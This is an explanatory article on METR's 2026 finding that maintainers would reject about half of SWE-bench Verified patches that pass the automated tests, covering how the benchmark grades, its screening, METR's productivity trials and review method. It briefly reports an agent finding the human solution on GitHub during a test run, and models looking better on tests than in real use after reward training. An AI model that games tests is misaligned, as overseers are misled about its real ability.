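# METR's 2026 finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI code that passes SWE-bench Verified

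## How SWE-bench Verified decides that a patch is correct (2023–2024)

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects, which AI developers use to measure how well language models repair software. A model receives a description of a fault and the code that contains it, then writes a change. A program runs tests on the changed code and marks the attempt pass or fail. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers of three of these projects would reject roughly half of the changes that pass. This result depends on the difference between what the program checks and what the maintainers check.

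### One change, from report to merge

Most large open-source projects keep their code on a public site such as GitHub, where anyone can propose a change. The process usually starts with an issue, a written report of a bug or a request for a change. Somebody writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and submits it as a pull request. Automatic checks, known as continuous integration, then run the project's tests and a linter, a program that checks formatting and style. A maintainer, a developer who can accept or refuse changes, reads the patch and often asks for corrections. If the maintainer is satisfied, they merge the patch into the main code.

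A very small example comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django checked new usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, where `^` stands for the start of the name, `$` for the end, and the brackets list the characters allowed in between. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Grosse reported the bug in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* and suggested the pattern `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, because `\Z` matches only at the very end.

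The project accepted the report, and a contributor submitted a patch. A reviewer objected that the tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. The contributor found that `\A` and `^` behave identically in this code, put `^` back and kept `\Z`. The project then closed the issue as fixed. The fix only replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines, and Django's published source code contains both changes.

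### From merged pull requests to tasks

That repair later became one of the benchmark's tasks. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, designed the procedure for creating tasks to need very little human work. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including Django, scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and pytest (a testing tool). They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that edited the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each human fix, and kept a pull request only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped cases where the tests called a function that the fix had introduced, since someone attempting the task could hardly guess its name. This left 2,294 tasks.

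For each task, SWE-bench splits the original pull request in two. The changes to test files are the "test patch", and everything else is the "golden patch", the human-written fix that the project merged. The text of the issue is the problem statement, and the code before the fix is the starting point. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines and the golden patch is about 33 lines, so a good part of the work is finding the right place to edit.

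### What the automated grader does

The model sees the issue and the old code. It does not see the golden patch or the tests. When it submits a patch, the automated grader restores the old code, installs it, adds the project's test patch, applies the model's patch and runs the test files that the original pull request had changed. It then consults two lists:

- FAIL_TO_PASS holds the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check that the patch resolves the issue.
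- PASS_TO_PASS holds the tests that passed both before and after. These are regression tests, and they check that the patch has not broken something that used to work.

A task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes. A test missing from the output counts as a failure. The grader pass rate is the share of tasks solved. In the original benchmark, the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests.

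In the Django case, a later version of the test file, archived as Debian's *test_validators.py*, contains two tests that each try a list of good usernames and a list of bad ones. Each bad list ends with "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. Both tests fail under the old pattern, because Django accepts that name instead of raising the expected error, and pass once the pattern uses `\Z`. They therefore belong on the benchmark's first list, while the older tests in the same file, such as those for minimum password length, can serve as regression tests.

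The grader passes any code with the right behaviour and never compares the model's patch with the golden patch. The pattern Grosse suggested also passes, though it differs slightly from the one Django merged. This is a strength of the design, because most bugs have several good fixes.

The issue gives away the answer, which some critics have called a "solution leak". Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, disagree because real bug reports often propose a fix and many projects ask for one. They seem right that this is realistic, but a task like this one then requires little more than finding two lines and editing them.

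### Agents and harnesses

In the first experiments, a search program chose some files, the researchers put them into the prompt, and the model wrote its patch in one go. The model could not explore the code itself. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Later systems work as agents, meaning that a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code by itself until it marks the task complete. The software that supplies the model's tools and keeps it running is the harness (many sources call it a scaffold). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a description of how that research group runs the benchmark, gives a typical setup. The model can run shell commands and edit files, receiving the output of each action before taking the next, within a fixed budget of text. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project history from after the issue, because it contains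 the human solution. In the prompt, Epoch AI also instructs the model not to modify the tests, since the project's own tests will grade the result.

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites GPT-4 scores on an easier subset of the benchmark that ranged from 2.7% in an early harness to 28.3% in a better one. Brand and Denain report a smaller difference from 2025, when a custom harness raised Claude 3.7's score on Verified from 62.3% to 70.2%. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. To compare models alone, the benchmark's developers keep a separate ranking in which every model runs in the same minimal harness, according to SWE-bench's site. A simple harness can still score well. In July 2025, SWE-bench's developers announced 65% on Verified with a harness of 100 lines of Python.

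Under any harness, the agent's first submission is final, because nobody reviews the patch and sends it back. The Django contributor, by contrast, got an objection and revised the work.

### Why OpenAI made the Verified subset

By mid-2024 OpenAI was using SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models, and suspected that the benchmark understated what models could do. Some tasks were nearly impossible. In one from scikit-learn, the issue reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that developers had agreed on in the pull request discussion. An agent that sees only the issue cannot know the wording, or even that a warning is needed.

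OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and hired 93 experienced Python developers to screen a random 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on the extent to which the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings for each question and discarded any task that scored 2 or 3 on either. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including tasks with other faults, OpenAI discarded 68.3%.

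That leaves about 540 tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of them, keeping as many as possible of those that would take a person more than an hour and picking the rest at random. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set in the best open-source harness, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The score rose partly because the new set had an easier mix of tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks at every level.

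The screening focused on tasks that a competent solver might fail unfairly, which matters for what METR later found. Both rated questions addressed this problem, one covering vague issues and the other covering false negatives, where the grader fails a correct patch. Developers could report false positives, where the grader passes a patch that should not be accepted, only in a free-text field. They could note there, for example, that the tests were easy to game. OpenAI did not ask them whether a patch that passed would be fit to merge.

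They estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer, rating 196 of the 500 tasks at under 15 minutes, 259 at between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 at over an hour. Brand and Denain add that only three tasks were rated at over four hours, and that the golden patches for the quickest group change five lines on average. The estimates may well be too low. When METR had engineers carry out four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four tasks is a small sample and nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the code.

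The set is also narrow. Django supplies nearly half of the tasks, and 87% of them are bug fixes.

### What the score came to be used for

Verified quickly became the version that people quoted. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it a standard metric in frontier model releases, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited it as a sign of progress. OpenAI also used the score to help track and forecast its models' ability to do software engineering on their own, so that it could judge how much risk they posed.

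| Date | System | Task set | Tasks solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, without agent tools | SWE-bench | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | Best entry on the public leaderboard | SWE-bench | 20% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, best open-source harness | Verified | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| Early 2025 | Leading models | Verified | 40–52% | METR |
| About August 2025 | Best published result | Verified | 74.9% | OpenAI |
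| February 2026 | Best published result | Verified | 80.9% | OpenAI |

The first two rows come from the harder, unscreened set, so the real improvement is a little smaller than it looks. Progress slowed to six points in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI stopped reporting the score after an audit found faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training.

Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects by themselves. That is a more modest claim than reading 80.9% as the share of real issues that an AI system can now deal with, but it still counts an issue as fixed when the tests pass.

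### What a maintainer judges and the tests do not

Django's issue tracker has fields for "Needs documentation", "Needs tests" and "Patch needs improvement", but the grader has no equivalent for any of them. The contributor's first version of the username fix would have passed the benchmark, because `\A` and `^` do the same thing there, but the reviewer sent it back for missing tests. An agent isn't penalized for leaving out new tests, since the grader uses the human contributor's tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that contributors write those tests to validate one specific change, not as a general standard for every possible solution.

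The grader also does not check style or scope. Maintainers expect a patch to follow the project's conventions, reuse its existing functions and leave unrelated code alone. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues reviewed 11 of the models' patches and found primitive code that made little use of existing libraries or the rest of the project, with little regard for the surrounding style. The human fixes often also improved the code's structure and prevented future problems. They warned that tests alone could not guarantee reliable work, because the models' code was often less readable or less efficient than a person's.

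The regression tests come only from the files that the original pull request touched, but a maintainer has to care about every feature that relies on the changed code. If a patch fixes the username check but breaks something that Django tests in a different file, the grader still marks it as a pass.

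## First evidence that passing tests was not enough (2025)

METR came to this gap while studying a different question, whether AI tools save experienced programmers time. In July 2025 it reported that the tools had slowed them down, although the leading models were already solving about half of SWE-bench Verified. A month later METR reviewed one agent's patches by hand to see whether the way benchmarks score code could explain the mismatch.

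### A trial with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomized controlled trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 issues in open-source projects they knew well. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and held contributors to strict standards. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

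Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each issue, the researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use generative AI. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool, or none if it seemed unlikely to help. Most of those using AI worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, and ran Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Once satisfied with the code, the developer submitted a pull request, made the changes the reviewer asked for, and reported the time spent before and after review.

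Counting lines of code or pull requests can make productivity look higher when developers have only written wordier code or split the same work into smaller pieces. In this study, the developers finalized the list of issues before random assignment, which mostly rules out that error. The measured time also included review, so a task wasn't finished as soon as the code worked.

The researchers measured the change in completion time:

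S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Issues actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Even after finishing, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

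The developers' forecasts for individual issues correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell a long job from a short one, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time a job took.

The exact size of the slowdown is uncertain. Before adjustment, issues in the AI group took 34% longer on average, but random assignment had put slightly harder issues in that group, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% estimate comes from a regression that corrects for this. The study had 16 developers and the confidence interval only just excludes zero, so it is also not certain that AI slowed them down at all. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what was measured is much harder to attribute to chance.

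Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. The researchers labelled what developers were doing in usable recordings of work on 74 issues, at a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent time instead on writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and were idle somewhat more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

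Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their code too well to need much help, and worked in large, complex projects. The AI's output was unreliable, and the models lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-time contributors have. The researchers warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save a lot of time.

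### Why the result was puzzling

Access to AI slowed developers down, which is surprising because the tool could resolve about half of SWE-bench Verified without human help and developers were free not to use it. Access would be unlikely to slow them down if they used AI only when it saved time. Over-optimism explains part of the slowdown, because people who overestimate a tool will use it on tasks where it doesn't help.

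Another possible explanation was that the trial's issues were harder. They took two hours on average, whereas OpenAI's annotators had estimated that about nine in ten Verified tasks would take under an hour. But METR had separately estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, and the trial included many issues of roughly that length. METR suspected that the scoring was responsible. AI developers increasingly train models with rewards that a program can compute, and such training would probably make models look better on tests than in use.

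### METR reviews an agent's patches by hand

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared the two kinds of scoring on 18 issues from the trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, or 1.3 hours on average. METR picked issues for which the human contributor had written tests, beginning with the shortest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on them alone in a simple harness, starting from the code as it was before the human fix.

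The researchers graded the agent's patches the way SWE-bench does, with the human contributor's hidden tests. The agent had internet access and found the human solution on GitHub in several runs, which METR excluded.

METR chose one run at random for each of the 18 issues and manually reviewed 15 of these runs before time ran short. Reviewers checked each patch for five kinds of problem and counted it as mergeable only if it had none.

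The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). This was close to benchmark scores at the time, so the issues were not unusually hard, judging by the tests alone. But none of the 15 patches could be merged as written, including the four that passed every test.

| Problem found on review | Patches that failed the tests (n=11) | Patches that passed the tests (n=4) |
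|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

The 89% figure excludes two tasks that needed no documentation. Each patch accounts for 25 percentage points in the right-hand column, so the first entry represents one patch, which passed every human-written test even though METR judged its core functionality faulty. All 11 patches that failed the tests were broken, so the tests produced no false negatives in this small sample.

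The test results mostly matched the reviewers' judgments of core functionality, but passing the tests was almost no guide to the rest of a patch's quality. Leaving core functionality aside, passing and failing patches both averaged three kinds of problem each.

A better prompt might have prevented some of these failures. METR's prompt asked the agent to test its work but did not mention documentation. The prompt is a weaker explanation for the formatting problems, because it told the agent to run any linting steps that the project had, and 11 of the 15 patches still had formatting, linting or type errors.

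### One patch that passed

One stdlib-js issue asked for a function that returns part of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. JavaScript's built-in function can split an emoji in half because the computer stores one emoji as several units. Given emoji of a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, for example, the new function should return the pizza when asked for the second character.

The human contributor's tests were thorough, with 26 cases in ten categories, including emoji with different skin tones, Hindi and Chinese text, and positions counted backwards from the end. The agent's code passed them all, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version.

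But stdlib-js already had a function for counting characters in this way. The human contributor used it, while the agent wrote its own helper to find every boundary between characters and counted those. The agent also added type checks that METR considered redundant. The pull request lacked adequate tests and documentation and had formatting problems, so it failed four of the five criteria. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it, the shortest time for any patch that passed the tests.

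### How much of the slowdown this explains

METR estimated that the four passing patches would take an average of 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time the original developers needed for the whole job. Across all 15 patches, the average was 42 minutes.

These figures show that code can pass the tests and still need considerable work, but they do not explain a slowdown. If a developer needs 78 minutes to write a fix from scratch and 42 minutes to repair the agent's attempt, starting from the attempt still saves time. METR acknowledged that these estimates are very rough. The developer also has to write the prompt, wait, and read the patch closely enough to find its faults, and some attempts are discarded. This extra work could plausibly use up the time saved. The follow-up therefore explains why a high benchmark score might bring little benefit in a project like this, and the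 rest of the slowdown probably comes from how people used the tools.

METR thought it unlikely that agents could fully resolve 75% of real pull requests, though the best SWE-bench Verified scores of the time might suggest they could. It left open whether this gap would last. The agent had made partial progress on documentation and tests, and more elaborate harnesses, better prompts or training with language models as judges might close it.

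### What the follow-up could not settle

The sample was tiny. If half of all passing patches were fit to merge, a random four would still contain no mergeable patch about one time in 16. The August result was good evidence that a gap existed for this agent in these projects, but the sample was too small to estimate the gap's size reliably.

METR's own staff reviewed the patches. They did not have a maintainer's authority over the code, and they estimated repairs by comparing each patch with the human one. They also didn't grade human patches on the same five criteria. Their standard was demanding, and a reviewer who insists on no faults might also reject a fair number of human pull requests on first submission.

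All the patches came from one model in one basic harness. Both projects are mature, with hundreds of contributors and high standards for tests and documentation. The same patches might have been acceptable in the many software projects that don't have such standards.

METR designed the March 2026 study to address most of these limitations. Actual maintainers reviewed 296 patches from several agents and, as a check on their own strictness, judged human-written fixes blind. The study still relied on mature open-source projects, but the human baseline shows how often human work also fails to meet those projects' standards.

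### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began trying to repeat the productivity trial with newer tools. Its February 2026 update described an experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of the developers came from the original trial. The other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
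|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to time saved, but both intervals include zero. METR called the data an unreliable signal, for reasons that reflect how programming had changed.

By late 2025 many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and a growing share refused to do half their work without AI. Developers who expected the most from AI therefore tended to stay out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

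Other problems arose once work had begun. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran an agent often did something else while it worked, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some also reported that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for instance in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote. Time saved is hard to interpret if the pull requests in the two groups differ in quality.

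METR concluded that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It based this mainly on conversations with participants and on the direction of the bias in its data, since the missing people and tasks were those expected to benefit most. It described the data as only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is firmer, saying the new data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration".

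That seems likely to be right, but the argument depends on developers' expectations. They kept tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed up the work, and the first trial had shown that such expectations could be badly wrong. The conclusion is more believable because the raw estimate for the returning developers moved in the same direction and the models had improved a great deal in the meantime.

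### Later measurements in 2026

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answers were that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR thinks that people use AI partly for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a nice but unimportant dashboard.

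METR had doubts about even the lower figures. Its own employees, who knew about the 40-point error in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

A pilot from November 2026 avoids the problem of developers choosing their own tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up. Nobody worked without AI, so the result shows how much one model improved on another, not what AI adds overall. The pilot also measured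 running time, which a computer can check, so it leaves out most of what a maintainer would look for.

The same limit applies to METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic, the developer of both models, because much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

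Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But they did not resolve significantly more issues. Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%, and they found no sign that the issues had become larger. They trace the difference to code review, which took longer and drew more comments, with reviewers sending a larger share of changes back for revision.

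## How METR had maintainers review the patches (March 2026)

For the larger study, METR had the patches reviewed by maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, rather than by its own staff. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush wrote the study, according to The Decoder. Becker and Rush had also worked on the trial in which AI slowed developers down. METR published the study in *Notes*, a series it describes as "Rough/unpolished research updates and speculation" and keeps separate from its main research.

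### Four maintainers from three projects

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on pytest and one on Sphinx, a documentation generator. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They do not include Django, the benchmark's largest source of tasks.

METR found that the models' grader pass rates on the 95 tasks were close to their rates on all 500. This is decent evidence that the 95 are of typical difficulty, but it can't show whether Django's maintainers would be as strict as the four who reviewed the patches.

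With so few reviewers, individual taste matters. One person judged every Sphinx patch and another judged every pytest patch, so nobody can separate their preferences from their projects' standards. METR split the scikit-learn patches randomly between two maintainers, so the results don't show how often they would agree about the same patch. METR calculated its confidence intervals by resampling patches, so the intervals account for the limited number of patches but not the limited number of maintainers. They are probably too narrow as a guide to what other maintainers would decide.

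METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers labelled their reviews high quality. The bonus discourages rushed reviews, but it may also encourage reviewers to look for faults that a busy volunteer would let pass.

### Patches from five models

METR took the patches from runs that Epoch AI had already stored, and did not run any agents itself for the study. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the original version), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. METR focused on Anthropic's models because they had led the benchmark for most of its history.

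METR used runs from before Epoch AI rebuilt its harness in February 2026, when the harness was fairly weak. In mid-2025 it used tools from SWE-Agent, an existing coding harness, and Brand and Denain found that some models often could not call those tools, which made their attempts fail. After the rebuild, the scores of the models Epoch AI retested rose significantly. METR guessed that the older harness lowered the grader's and the maintainers' scores about equally, but did not test this.

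The golden patches were also much smaller than those in the August review, changing about 17 lines on average compared with more than 500. METR therefore warned against comparing the two sets of results directly.

METR excluded the roughly 2% of stored patches that were corrupted. It also deleted debugging files that the agents had left behind, because nobody had told them to clean up. The exceptions were the first few patches, where METR left the files in and told the maintainers to ignore them. METR then uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, with the code in its historical state.

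### Which patches the maintainers saw

For the main analysis, METR sent maintainers only the AI patches that had passed the automated grader. It counted every patch that failed the grader as one a maintainer would reject.

| Model | Patches that passed the grader | Approximate share of the 95 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 63% |
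| GPT-5 | 61 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 66% |
| Total | 265 | 56% |

The study's headline count of 296 AI patches is 31 higher than this total because METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the grader, some in a pilot and some in a later check. METR did not choose these patches at random, and in the main analysis it counted them as rejected whatever the maintainers thought of them. Some reports overlook the failed patches. AttractivePenguin's *SWE-bench Scores Are Lying to You*, for example, describes all 296 patches as having passed.

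The rule for failing patches saved much reviewing, since the five models made about 475 attempts at the 95 tasks and roughly 200 failed. It assumes that the grader never fails a patch that a maintainer would merge, and any such patch makes the merge rate too low. METR considered this assumption reasonable because OpenAI had screened the benchmark for unfair tests and the 31 extra reviews turned up very few such patches, although OpenAI had reported flawed tests two weeks before METR published. The rule doesn't affect the share of passing patches that maintainers rejected, because that calculation excludes failing patches.

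### Why METR mixed in human patches

METR also had the maintainers review 47 randomly selected golden patches, about half of the total, in the same way. The purpose was to tell whether a low acceptance rate for an agent's patches meant that the patches were poor or that the maintainers were stricter in the study than in their own projects.

Every golden patch had already passed a real review. If the study had reproduced that review perfectly, the maintainers would have accepted all 47. They accepted 32, or about 68%. Some rejections may reflect differences in taste, and others may reflect standards that have risen since the original merge.

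METR divides the agents' merge rates by this golden baseline. The reasoning is simple if strictness affects human and AI code alike. Suppose a share *p* of an agent's patches is good enough to merge, and the maintainers accept only 68% of patches that are good enough. Then

observed merge rate = 0.68 × *p*

and dividing by 0.68 recovers *p*. An observed rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

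The assumption may not hold exactly. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul argues that good and bad style depend on a maintainer's opinion. The golden baseline corrects for a maintainer who is hard to please in general, but not for one who particularly dislikes a habit more common in AI code, such as long comments. A real project would have to deal with that dislike too, so removing its effect entirely would make the result less realistic.

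### Reviewing in waves

Several models had usually solved the same issue, so a maintainer could have to review several patches for it. METR split the reviews into waves, each of which included an issue at most once and mixed patches from different models. This kept maintainers from comparing patches for the same issue side by side, but they could still remember earlier ones. A maintainer who had already seen a neat solution might judge a clumsy one more harshly in a later wave.

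METR tested for this with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome changes with several factors at once. The outcome was 1 if the maintainer merged the patch and 0 if not:

merge decision = *b* × wave number + model effect + issue effect + error

The model and issue effects account for differences in how well models write patches and how easy issues are. If maintainers grew harsher over time, *b* would be negative. METR estimated it at 0.016 (standard error 0.037, p = 0.67). This means the probability of a merge rose by 1.6 percentage points with each wave, an increase that chance alone could easily produce.

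This is reassuring, but the test is not very sensitive. Given the standard error, the change per wave could be anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 9. For an issue that appeared in five waves, that could add up to a fall of 23 points or a rise of 35. Drift of that size would probably distort comparisons between models only a little, since each wave contained patches from several of them.

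The regression's 329 observations also do not match the study's patch counts. METR describes them as patches that passed the grader and went to maintainers, but the 265 AI patches and 47 golden patches total only 312. Adding the 31 failing patches gives 343. METR does not explain the difference. Maintainers may have reviewed some patches twice, but this is only a guess.

### How blind the review was

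METR did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers knew that humans had written some of the patches, but METR did not tell them that these were the fixes their own projects had merged.

METR acknowledges that maintainers may still have guessed which patches were written by AI. An active maintainer could remember a golden patch, or recognize it from the current code. A maintainer who had seen four solutions to one issue would also know that at least three were not the original. And AI code tends to contain certain mistakes and stylistic habits.

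Maintainers do guess in their ordinary work whether AI wrote a patch. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated code. Contributors had disclosed using AI in only 14% of them. Maintainers' reasons for flagging or closing the pull requests ranged from concrete faults, such as a failed build, to a feeling that the code looked like AI. The study does not establish how often such feelings are right, and METR did not ask its maintainers to guess who had written each patch, so it is unknown how well the blinding worked.

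If the blinding failed, the agents' adjusted merge rate is probably too low. A maintainer who distrusts AI might judge a recognizable AI patch more harshly, which lowers the agents' merge rate, and one who recognizes a golden patch might approve it too easily, which raises the baseline. The maintainers can't have approved every golden patch this way, though, because they rejected about 15 of the 47.

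### What the maintainers recorded

The maintainers worked in GitHub's normal review pages. For each patch they decided whether to accept it or request changes, and explained the decision in their own words. They also filled in a form:

- **Reason for rejection.** The choices were a failure of core functionality (the patch did not resolve the issue, or had bugs), damage to other code, and poor code quality, such as wordy code or a breach of the project's conventions.
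- **Progress.** The maintainer rated how far the patch had come towards something mergeable, from 0 to 100%.
- **Time.** The maintainer reported how long the review took, and estimated how long it would take to write a proper pull request from scratch.
- **Confidence.** The maintainer rated their certainty about the decision from 1 to 10.

In a real project, a request for changes usually starts another round of work, and many pull requests that receive one are later merged. METR's maintainers had no separate option for a patch that could not be fixed, so "would not be merged" means only that the maintainer would not merge the patch as submitted. The progress rating separates a patch that needs a small correction from one that has barely started.

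### How the study differed from real review

METR asked the maintainers to review the patches exactly as they would in their own projects, with two exceptions.

The first exception was that METR told maintainers to ignore any requirement that a pull request include tests, because nobody had properly asked the agents to write any. This clearly favours the agents. All four passing patches in the August review lacked adequate tests, so a maintainer applying the usual rules might have sent back nearly all of the new ones. The exception may also have helped the golden patches, since a golden patch does not include the tests. But it hides the fact that the human contributors had written tests and the agents mostly had not.

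The other exception was the lack of continuous integration. METR could not keep the projects' automatic checks working on such old code, so maintainers had no test results or linter reports. METR instead told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests.

Reviewing without automated check results probably favours the agents too, though less clearly. Brand and Denain cite research by Wang and colleagues in which some AI patches that had passed the grader's limited selection of tests broke other features when the researchers ran the whole test suite. Full checks would have exposed these patches, and a linter would have caught formatting errors that a human reader can miss. But a maintainer without test results may be more cautious about a patch that looks risky. In a working project, an agent could also read the failed checks and fix its code before review.

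The age of the issues could bias the result in either direction. Half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier. Maintainers had to judge old code, perhaps without remembering why it was written that way, and may have applied today's standards to it. That would lower acceptance of both human and agent patches, so the golden baseline should correct for much of the effect. But old, public issues give the models an advantage, because their training data probably included the later code and possibly the fix itself, so they might do worse on new issues.

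The agents' largest disadvantage was that they had a single attempt. Human contributors had often revised the golden patches after review, so the maintainers were comparing the agents' drafts with finished work. If METR had used the contributors' first drafts, the golden baseline would probably have been lower and the agents' adjusted merge rates higher. In practice, people also often revise what agents write. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites earlier research in which projects merged most pull requests written with Claude Code, nearly half of them only after human revision.

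These departures do not fully cancel out, and their importance depends on the question. METR's merge rates probably overstate how often a project could merge an agent's patch unchanged, but greatly understate how often a patch could become mergeable after a comment or two. The overstatement is mainly because the maintainers ignored missing tests. METR suggests that a future study should compare how long agents and humans take to produce a finished patch, which would include the time spent on revisions after review.

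### What METR does not claim

METR's central claim is that people who read benchmark scores naively can overestimate how useful agents are without better instructions or human feedback. They would take a score of 60% to mean that the model can resolve 60% of real open-source issues.

METR thinks better prompts and harnesses could probably fix many of the remaining problems, such as poor code quality and failure to follow a project's standards. It says it is not claiming that the agents cannot pass a maintainer's review. According to The Decoder, Becker argued on X that if AI capabilities double every three to six months, even a two- to tenfold gap in performance will close quickly.

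METR also says it did not compare AI with humans under equal conditions, because human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The 68% baseline corrects for the reviewers' strictness, and the study does not fairly estimate how much better human programmers are than AI.

METR accepts that benchmarks contain useful information and that people can use them to compare models. It advises forecasters to treat a benchmark as one piece of evidence about what AI can do in practice. It is similarly cautious about its own study, which used part of one benchmark, a single harness and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. It adds that maintainers' standards may change substantially as agents write and review more of the code.

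## What METR found, and what “half” refers to

METR found that merge rates, adjusted for how strictly the maintainers had judged human code, averaged 24.2 percentage points below grader pass rates across the five models (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points (standard error 2.2). Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance in the sample of patches, but the size of the adjusted gap depends heavily on 47 human fixes. Much of the confusion about the study comes from mixing adjusted and unadjusted figures.

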